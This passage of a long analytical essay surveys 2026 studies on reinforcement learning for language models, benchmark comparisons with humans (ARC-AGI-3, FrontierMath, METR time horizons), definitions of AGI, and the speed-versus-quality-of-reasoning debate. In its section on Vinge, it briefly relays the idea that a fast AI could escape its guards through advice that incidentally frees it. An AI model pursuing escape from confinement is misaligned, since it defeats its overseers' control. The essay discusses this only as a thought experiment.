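*Scaling Up RL*, a separate NVIDIA report, shows how far a small model can improve with long training, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 136,000 problems, in eight successive runs that took about 16,000 processor-hours. Scores rose by 14.7 per cent on mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. These scores average single attempts, so the base model might have matched the trained one if both had been given many attempts at each problem. Some of the gain on puzzles also came from formatting, because the base model kept putting its answers in the wrong kind of marker. On several harder types of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress.

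Two studies from 2026 support the view that short training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with a billion parameters through 13 stages of training. They planted mistakes in its solutions and tested how well they could detect the mistakes from its internal activity. Detection got no easier as training went on, which they take to mean that the model's reasoning hadn't changed. However, the first stage they examined came after 200 steps of training, so they would have missed any earlier change. Pass@256 also rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent (from 121 to 124 of 128 problems), which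 doesn't fit the simplest version of their conclusion.

Yinuo Liu's *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why trained models lose solutions. Liu treats a language model as a fixed set of strategies whose probabilities add up to one, so training can make one strategy more probable only by making others less so. If each strategy is the only way to solve certain problems, every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder. That is a strong assumption, because if one strategy does nearly as well on every problem as the best strategy for it, training can favour that strategy without losing anything. A more important limit is that Liu's model assumes training can't create new strategies, which is the point in dispute. It can therefore explain how training narrows a language model's reach, but it can't show that training never extends it.

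Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a more practical explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate p is probably about 1/8, which makes pass@256 equal to 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or within about one part in 10¹⁵ of 1. Further practice on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it makes the model's solutions less varied. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 problems, going through the full set 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

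Despite that decline, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though more went from solvable to unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. GRPO would have learned nothing from these problems, but their method gives every failed attempt a negative score, which makes the model less likely to repeat it and more likely to try something else. Their full method kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level on all four benchmarks. The gain was 10 percentage points on the 2025 AIME, which is only three of its 30 problems, and less than half a point on the others.

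A little outside help produces larger gains. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first found which problems a model could barely solve, or not solve at all, in 256 attempts. They chose 20 near that boundary, showed the model worked solutions from a teacher, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, three such rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by half a point. The result shows that reinforcement learning can turn a few examples into a reliable skill, but the new ideas came from the teacher. It therefore doesn't show that a model can find such ideas by itself, which it would have to do on a problem that nobody has solved.

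Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the two sides. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some much more common than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the common digits narrowed the network's range, while on the rare ones it widened the range at first, then narrowed it as the network forgot the common digits. They argue that language models behave similarly. In their view, the gains are visible on unfamiliar puzzles like ProRL's because there is little to forget, whereas on mathematics the losses hide them. Digit recognition is very different from mathematical reasoning, but the explanation fits what Chen and colleagues observed.

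The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but that the usual method does so only slightly and often loses as much as it gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) says that ordinary training only strengthens reliable solutions, and recommends treating the preservation of rare solutions and the discovery of new ones as separate tasks. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones. None tested training on the scale that leading companies now use, so it is unclear whether much more training leads to more discovery.

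### Whether language models are the wrong design

Some critics think no amount of such training will be enough, because the design itself is wrong. Plenty of evidence shows that current models reason unreliably. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 300 papers and lists recurring failures such as brittle reasoning over many steps, a weak grasp of causes, poor performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem and unreliable checking of a model's own work. Valle and Reid cite evidence that models sometimes handle a task with a collection of narrow rules instead of one general method. These failures are evidence against the design only if better training can't remove them.

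The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made the best-known argument that systems producing one token at a time can't be made reliable over long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, then an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, a 10,000-token answer has less than a one in 20,000 chance of staying on course.

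The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. But a model that notices a wrong turn can go back, and reinforcement learning encourages this because attempts that recover earn the reward. Success then depends on the rate of errors that the model fails to correct. To succeed half the time over 10,000 tokens, it has to keep that rate below about 0.007 per cent per token, which is demanding but possible. The weakness LeCun described is real, since accuracy on the swapping puzzles of Guo and colleagues fell steeply as solutions got longer. But AI systems have also reportedly solved open mathematical problems in 2026. If those proofs hold up, developers can manage errors over long arguments with the help of checkers.

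LeCun also argues that text is too poor a source for understanding the physical world. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, then use those predictions to plan. Defenders of language models reply that many of these models already learn from images, and that agents get feedback from the tools they use. Success in mathematics is weak evidence for either side, because a proof doesn't require much knowledge of how objects move. Someone could accept the 2026 results and still expect language models to fall short of people at laboratory work or running a factory.

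Another objection is that models don't learn on the job. A mathematician who spends five years on a problem comes to understand it in ways that are hard to write down, while a deployed model has frozen parameters and starts each task with only its notes. Developers can partly make up for this by retraining a model on records of its work, which gives every copy the new skill at once, whereas a person has to teach colleagues one at a time. Transformers could also keep training during use, but the 2026 studies show why this is risky. Practice on new and difficult problems can damage skills the model already had, and everyday work seldom comes with a checker. Chen and colleagues limited the damage by choosing which problems the model trained on, which suggests that forgetting is largely a problem with the training method.

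Critics also argue that models need far more data than people do. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by early adolescence, while developers train leading models on more than ten trillion tokens, about a hundred thousand times as many. This comparison overstates how efficiently the child learns, because it leaves out the evolution that shaped the child's brain and everything the child learns by seeing and touching. LeCun himself estimates that a four-year-old has seen at least as much data as a large language model gets from text. His estimate supports his call for training on video, but it weakens the claim that people learn from far less data.

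Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation for little feedback. In the set-up that Yue and colleagues used, eight attempts can take 65,000 tokens, and the model receives only eight verdicts of right or wrong. More practice can partly make up for this, since programs can generate puzzles and check the answers without limit. The results of Cai and colleagues also suggest that a model can learn a great deal from 20 well-chosen examples. The inefficiency does the most harm in research, where there may be no examples of the idea a problem needs and the model may succeed too rarely to learn from rewards.

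## How current systems compare with people on reasoning tasks

The experiments on training used small models, so they can't show how well the largest ones reason. To measure that, researchers give leading systems tasks that people have also done.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests that ordinary people can pass but that are hard for AI systems. The player gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan a way to reach the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses a human reference group of about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. They attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session.

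The score rewards economy as well as success. On each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. besthub.dev's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4%* gives the formula:

level score = min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²).

A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1 per cent.

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that each game is solvable by at least some people. Many individual testers scored far below 100 per cent. A tester who finished a level in one and a half times the baseline number of actions would score 44 per cent on it. OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent. The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, had a similarly loose standard. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and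 ten people tried each task, and at least two had to solve it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored very differently on the games with two harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and send its actions back. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
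|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long.

About five weeks before it released Astra, OpenAI showed how much the harness can affect a model's score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters,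 the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth as much output.

Astra's results suggest that memory matters more than the amount of thought per move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher at the lowest reasoning setting with the provider's harness than at the highest setting with the standard one. The lowest setting should produce little private reasoning to preserve, so how the harnesses handle the rest of the history presumably accounts for much of the gap.

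ARC Prize defends the standard harness because the harness treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Equal treatment makes the standard harness the better test for comparing models. The provider's harness is closer to the human test in one respect, since the human testers remembered their earlier moves and the reasons for them. But the testers had no scratch pad, so neither harness matches their conditions exactly.

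On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra in two months. Press coverage often compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with the 99.9 per cent Astra scored on its provider's harness, which mixes two test setups. With the provider's harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

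Other companies soon caught up. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. The systems probably used their providers' own features to get these scores, because the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent. The best systems therefore do at least as well as the general public on these games. But the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize warns that they lack the complexity of the real world.

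### Expert mathematics with known answers

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares systems with a far more expert group of people. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, at the level of research in their own fields. They know the answers, and a program can check them.

When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of it. The 29.2 per cent that Yuan and colleagues cited came later. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98 per cent for Astra. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) gives the figure as 97.6 per cent, or all but one of the 43 problems. Astra then solved the remaining problem, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish leading systems.

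In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Earlier scores probably understated what models could do, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer on file is wrong.

It is hard to say which people Astra has equalled here. A number theorist who wrote one of the problems can solve it, but would probably struggle with most of the others, which come from distant fields. Before Tier 4 existed, Epoch gave eight teams of strong mathematics students and specialists four and a half hours to work on 23 FrontierMath problems. The average team solved about a fifth of them. A system that solves all of Tier 4 has more breadth than any individual mathematician, though it may still be behind each of them in their own speciality.

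The format also makes the work easier than research. Someone has already chosen a question that has an answer and stated it precisely. The model only has to produce the answer, which it can sometimes reach through numerical experiments or a good guess without being able to prove it.

### Long tasks

Most paid work takes much longer than a puzzle. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, tracks how AI systems perform as tasks get longer. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI systems on the same tasks. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. The system may finish much faster.

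To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, h / 4^(1/b). If b is small, this is a small fraction of h.

The slope of the curve, b, was small for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. In February 2026, METR estimated that the model had a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks that take people about 14.5 hours, and an 80 per cent chance on tasks that take only about one hour. It later lowered these estimates somewhat. The original estimates imply that b is about 0.53. The same curve would put 95 per cent success at tasks of about three minutes, although the formula is not reliable that far from the middle.

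Errors that build up with time explain only part of this gap. If the model ran the same risk of failure in every minute of work, its chance of success would halve every 14.5 hours, and it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of nearly five hours. The measured figure is about a fifth of that. Tasks that take people equally long must therefore differ a lot in how hard they are for the model, so that it fails some short ones and completes some very long ones. This variation is lost when performance is reduced to a single horizon. Few employers would keep a programmer who failed half of all two-day assignments, so a 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard.

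The measurements become unreliable at the top of the range. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If a set had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, a model that solved two of them would have a success rate of 40 per cent on them. One more lucky run would raise that rate to 60 per cent and move the 50 per cent point from below these tasks to above them.

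METR therefore treats any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It had already enlarged the task set once, and when it re-estimated 14 models after that change, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). Longer tasks are hard to add because a skilled person has to spend days on each one to time it. METR also skips some models. Its horizons show rapid progress up to early 2026, but they can't show how far the newest systems have got or whether progress has slowed.

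### Open-ended research

Much of the work in research is choosing what to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents could not have learned the results in training because the papers were unpublished. The human comparison group was the papers' authors, who had worked on the same questions and then judged the agents' work.

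The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. The systems could therefore carry out a research project from beginning to end, but they did not produce research that specialists would accept.

Two cases is a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone approaches their question differently. NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of the papers people submit, so rejection is a normal result for people too. Both models are also older than Astra. Still, the study fits a pattern in which AI systems do better the more exactly someone else has specified the task. The open mathematical problems that AI systems reportedly solved in 2026 fit this pattern too, because people had already stated the questions.

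### Which errors remain

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the mistakes that researchers have found in language models. "Fundamental" failures come from the models' design and appear across many tasks. Others are confined to one field, or appear only when someone rewords a question slightly. Much of the evidence comes from models such as GPT-4 and o1-mini, which are now several generations old.

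Some of the failures have since shrunk or disappeared. The survey reports that even advanced models struggle to infer a rule from a few examples, a skill the first two ARC-AGI tests require. But GPT-6.2 scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 per cent.

Models have also improved at reasoning about what other people believe. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally holds a false belief says that Sally will look in the basket. GPT-4 had trouble with such problems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much better results for Astra on the Sally–Anne test, causal reasoning and chains of look-ups, all without a written chain of thought. Astra reached at least 98 per cent on 10 of 37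 tests, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. But Song and colleagues also found that small changes in wording could make a model fail problems it had solved, and a high score on a standard set of questions doesn't rule that out.

The evidence on memory is more mixed. The survey cites evidence that old information interferes with newer updates far more in language models than in people. Dong and colleagues likewise traced failures on their abstract machines to losing track of deep nesting and of facts from much earlier in the text. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that some apparent lapses come from the harness and disappear when it stores more, though others may not. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), users have complained that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that scored 100 per cent on the games, repeats steps in loops during long tasks and stops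 to ask odd questions. These complaints are anecdotal.

New models are also still unreliable about facts. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test scored from −100 to +100, penalises wrong answers, so a model does better to admit that it doesn't know. The best score in autumn 2026 was 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). New models are inconsistent too. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, by OpenAI's own figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If all the questions were equally hard, that would mean about 91 per cent on any one attempt, which is still low enough that someone doing accounts with the model would need to check every figure.

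The survey also covers failures that people share. Models give too much weight to the first number they see, and they change their answers when someone reorders or rephrases the options. Psychologists first described these biases in people, and Song and colleagues think models pick them up partly from human writing and from human raters. The biases make models less trustworthy, but don't by themselves put models below human level.

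The improvements also weaken the survey's claim that some failures are fundamental. If the newest models are still transformers, at least the trouble with inferring rules came from training or scale rather than the basic design.

### Whether there is a single threshold

At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). ARC Prize tested the model and called it a major milestone, but declined to call it AGI. Brockman and ARC Prize did not seriously disagree about what Astra could do, but they defined AGI differently.

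OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". High scores on puzzles and mathematics can't show that a system meets this standard, because it concerns performance at jobs. OpenAI's GDPval test is more relevant because it compares a model's output with that of professionals on tasks from their occupations. However, EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra. Brockman's announcement therefore went beyond the evidence that Astra meets his company's own definition.

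ARC Prize instead judges a system by whether it can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that could do most office work would still fail this standard if it had needed a vast number of examples to learn the work. Requiring "any skill" is also far stricter than requiring "most", since a system would fail if it couldn't learn even one skill that humans can.

An older claim that machines had reached human level uses a more generous standard. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues from other disciplines answered yes. They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection or competence at everything. People count as generally intelligent even though no one is competent at everything. They also think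 a machine's intelligence need not resemble ours.

A month later, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, and the best model scored 0.37 per cent on games that members of the public could learn in minutes. The harness made the models look worse at the games than they were. Even if the score had been accurate, Chen and his colleagues could have replied that a gap in one area is compatible with general intelligence, while ARC Prize would have treated the gap as decisive evidence against it.

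*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) tries to measure how closely AI systems match the abilities of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities drawn from a long-established theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory and the long-term storage of new memories. Each contributes up to 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60. Both scored close to zero on storing new memories, because their parameters are fixed after training.

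By this standard, notes and summaries like those that raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't fully count. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a system uses a strong ability to make up for a missing one, such as a very long context in place of lasting memory. Someone who cares only whether the work gets done would count them, since people also use notebooks.

The limit of 10 per cent per ability has a large effect on a system's score. On a plain average, a system that is three times as good as an educated adult at nine of ten abilities, on some agreed scale, and has none of the tenth is 2.7 times as good as the adult. If no ability can count for more than the adult's own level, the system scores 90 per cent, just short of the adult. If it has to equal the adult in everything, its score is that of its weakest ability, which is zero.

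The abilities of real systems are almost as uneven. Astra has worked through a set of problems that no single mathematician could finish, while leading models still state falsehoods that a careful person would avoid. This unevenness also makes AI systems hard to rank against each other. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put that model at the top of its general index, although the model came first in only four of the nine tests and was behind several rivals in office work. GPT-6.2 Astra later got its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

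Passing one hard test does not reliably predict that a current AI system will pass others, so a single "human level" threshold is not a useful summary of its abilities. A person who can solve research-level mathematics, by contrast, can nearly always remember last week's conversation. Current systems met some definitions of "human level" before 2026 and others during that year, but they have not yet met the strictest.

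A system with uneven abilities can accomplish more when people or other programs can make up for its weaknesses. A mathematician can choose a good question, get expert help from the system in answering it, and use a program to check the result. If the system has to handle the whole project alone, its weakest necessary ability limits what it can achieve. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, neither paper was good despite the excellent engineering. More copies of the same agents would have finished the engineering sooner, but every copy would have had the same weakness in judging what made a good paper.

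## Whether better reasoning differs in kind from faster reasoning

Whether better reasoning differs in kind from faster reasoning depends on how far an agent can make up for poor judgement by thinking for much longer. Some thinkers hold that a mind greater than ours could only be faster and have more memory, because people can already carry out any computation.

### The pencil-and-paper argument

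In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a short list of rules. He modelled it on a person calculating on paper. He also showed that one such machine, called a universal machine, can imitate any other whose description is on its tape. Nobody has found a method of calculation that a universal machine can't carry out, and a patient person can follow the same rules. If thinking is a kind of computation, a person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of any mind's thinking, even a much better mind's.

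People's slips only slightly weaken the argument if they are independent. Suppose a person gets one step in twenty wrong. If they do each step three times and take the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 0.7 per cent, and with nine repetitions it falls to about one in 30,000. Extra time can therefore improve accuracy, which is part of reasoning quality, but it can't correct a mistake that the person makes every time, such as a misread rule.

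The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, makes the bolder claim that no part of reality is beyond human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If brains lack only speed or memory, Deutsch replies, people can add both from outside, as they have long done with pencil and paper and now do with computers. If Rees means that people could not understand some truths whatever tools they had, Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, reproduces the passage.

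Deutsch concludes that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. He guesses that a true AI would be one too, and that a mind gains this ability in a single jump. If so, no mind could surpass people in the way people surpass chimpanzees. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) writes that human brains can think anything such an AI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can equalise both.

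Deutsch's claim goes well beyond Turing's result, which is about following rules. It is about finding explanations, which he thinks people do by making creative guesses and criticising them. Nobody knows how to write that process as a program, so nobody can prove that it can find every explanation. The success of science so far is weaker evidence than it looks, because the record consists of problems that people managed to solve. One reply in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that if there were an idea no human could think of, no human could name it.

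In *Universality and security amplification*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks a similar question about groups. He imagines a reasoner that can respond only to the billion most common questions. Many copies of it work together by breaking a hard question into easier ones. With enough copies, the group might become as smart as anyone likes, or it might get stuck at some level. Christiano calls a reasoner universal if its groups don't get stuck. He argues that if people are universal, a finite set of simple questions and answers must be enough to build any reasoning, because a person can put only a limited number of questions into words in a lifetime.

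Christiano doesn't claim to know how small that set could be, and he accepts that dividing up the work loses some abilities. A person who learned French from examples may be unable to explain how they translate a sentence. If no member of the group sees the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough division the group may only be able to look words up in a dictionary. *Towards formalizing universality* also leaves open whether some kinds of reasoning work even though people can't understand them.

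### The cost of running a better mind by hand

The pencil-and-paper argument assumes that a person who wants to do a better mind's thinking on paper already has that mind's program. A monkey with an infinitely fast computer would still not know how to use it to get bananas.

In principle they could search for one. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs every possible program in turn, giving more time to the shorter ones. If some program of *l* bits solves a problem in *t* steps, and there is a quick way to check the solution, Levin's procedure solves it in roughly

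2ˡ × t steps.

The procedure uses no insight, yet for any given program the factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem gets. That supports the view that better thinking is only faster thinking. But for a program of 100 bits, about the length of 13 typed characters, the factor is about 10³⁰. A reasoner with relevant knowledge doesn't have to start from all possible programs, and every ten bits it guesses correctly make the search about a thousand times shorter.

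Running the program by hand is slow too. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. A person who did one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 63,000 years to produce one token.

At the end, the person wouldn't understand the token's part in the argument. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* compares this to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. If anything there understands Chinese, it is the whole system, not the person. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I", but Einstein could read his notes, grasp the important points and reason further with them. The commenter adds that a small child could learn to manipulate logical symbols without knowing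 why.

Deutsch could reply that he meant people would come to understand the better mind's ideas because someone could explain them, not that people would follow rules blindly. That may be true, but it rests on his conjecture about explanation, and Turing's proof doesn't support it. It also leaves open how long people would take to find the explanation by themselves.

### Fast dogs and specialised minds

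In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity". He thought speed alone would make such a mind hard to confine. If it ran a million times faster than its guards, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute, and over years of its own time it could come up with advice that incidentally set it free. But he expected "strong superhumanity" to be profoundly different. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up to do a thousand years of thinking, would reach a single human insight, though he thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the mind first.

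The dog example shows that speed isn't enough for every mind, but Deutsch can accept that. A dog can't follow the rules of a Turing machine or learn a new skill by working out what each part of it is for, so it falls below his threshold. The quality claim is true only if there is a further gap above the human level, and the dog example isn't evidence of one.

Deutsch's own account of prehistory gives the quality claim more support. He thinks that people with fully capable brains lived through hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis because their cultures suppressed new ideas. He agrees with Matt Ridley that larger populations speed up progress, but says population has never been the biggest factor, citing ancient Athens. On this view, a huge amount of thinking can produce almost nothing when people think badly. Deutsch attributes the difference to ideas and habits that anyone could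 learn, not to the brain. Even so, the quality of reasoning can vary enormously between groups of universal explainers, and a group with bad habits may not discover better ones for a very long time.

Bostrom grants, in an endnote to his chapter on the forms of superintelligence, that people could solve any computable problem, very slowly, by carrying out a Turing machine's steps. His quality superintelligence is therefore a mind that does what people can't do in practice. One way to create one, according to *Superintelligence 5*, is to give a digital mind dedicated software for subjects in which people have to rely on slow general reasoning. People already have something like this for vision, which lets them recognise a friend's face at once. Few could do the same by arithmetic on the brightness of each point in a photograph.

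Specialised systems of this kind already exist. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes, with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch said that the case for specialised hardware "falls victim to the same argument" as the case for more speed and memory. A general-purpose computer can imitate a specialised one, but it may take far longer. The DeepMind paper also suggests that automating existing human abilities and running them at much greater scale and speed could produce results qualitatively beyond what people achieve, so such results would not prove that a system thinks in a new way.

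### How depth changes the value of speed

The earlier example of a proof with 10²⁰ possible routes is one case of a general model of search. If a solution lies *d* steps deep and each step offers *b* options, trying every route takes bᵈ trials, so with a budget of N trials the solver can reach a depth of

d = log N / log b.

If a problem offers ten options at each step, a solver can try every sequence of 12 steps in 10¹² trials. A solver that works 10,000 times faster gets through 10¹⁶ trials in the same time and reaches 16 steps, only four more. If better judgement leaves three options worth trying at each step instead of ten, the original 10¹² trials are enough for about 25 steps.

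| Steps to the solution | Trials with 10 options | Trials with 3 options | Speed-up needed to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 81 | about 120 times |
| 12 | 10¹² | about 530,000 | about 1.9 million times |
| 25 | 10²⁵ | about 850 billion | about 12 trillion times |

Extra speed cuts the time for every problem by the same factor, while better judgement cuts it by a factor that grows exponentially with the problem's depth. On a shallow problem, either can substitute for the other, and a fast, mediocre reasoner may finish first. On a deep one, no realistic speed-up makes up for worse judgement, even though both reasoners would eventually solve it. In this model, better reasoning doesn't differ in kind from faster reasoning, but the speed-up needed to match it depends on the problem's depth.

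Narrowing the search takes good judgement, because it can also exclude the solution. If the solver discards the right option at one step in twenty, its three-option search has only about a 28 per cent chance of containing a given 25-step solution.

The model understates the value of speed because real solvers get partial results. Suppose a solver with ten options at each step can recognise a correct intermediate result after every six steps. A 24-step problem then becomes four searches of a million trials each, or 4 million trials instead of 10²⁴. A 10,000-fold speed-up would let this solver complete 10,000 times as many stages in the same time, instead of only four more steps. A proof checker such as Lean provides only part of this help, because it can confirm that an intermediate statement is true but not whether it leads towards the theorem.

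The model also leaves out learning. Suppose a solver spends half of its 10¹² trials on easier problems, and this practice improves its judgement enough to cut its options at each step from ten to three. The remaining trials are then enough to reach more than 24 steps. Vinge's dog would gain nothing from its thousand years if its judgement stayed the same. Whether a long-running AI system is more like the dog or the student depends on how much it can learn from its own work. If its parameters are frozen, it can learn only through its notes.

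A solver can reason better, rather than just faster, by changing how it represents the problem. Suppose two opposite corner squares are cut off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the board, each covering two neighbouring squares. Trying out placements means searching a vast number of combinations. But each domino covers one black square and one white, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board. On a larger board, the search gets exponentially longer, while the colour argument stays the same length. Searching faster would never produce the idea of counting colours, because the search only considers placements.

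Deutsch raises a related objection to all models of this kind. He agrees that trying to understand something is a search through a space of ideas too large to search completely. But the goal in chess is fixed, whereas a person trying to understand something keeps revising the goal. A program that excluded most ideas in advance might therefore exclude the ones it needed. His objection is weaker for an open conjecture in mathematics, where the statement to prove is fixed, though mathematicians often make progress on conjectures by finding a better question.

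### Extra time on reasoning tests

Psychologists have measured what people gain from extra time when their ability stays the same. In 2004, Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Edward Curley published an experiment on the SAT, an American university admissions test. In two national sittings, some candidates got a 30-minute verbal section with 27 or 23 questions instead of 35, or a mathematics section with 20 or 17 instead of 25. Candidates with the shortest versions had about 50% more time per question. The researchers compared scores on the questions that the long and short versions shared.

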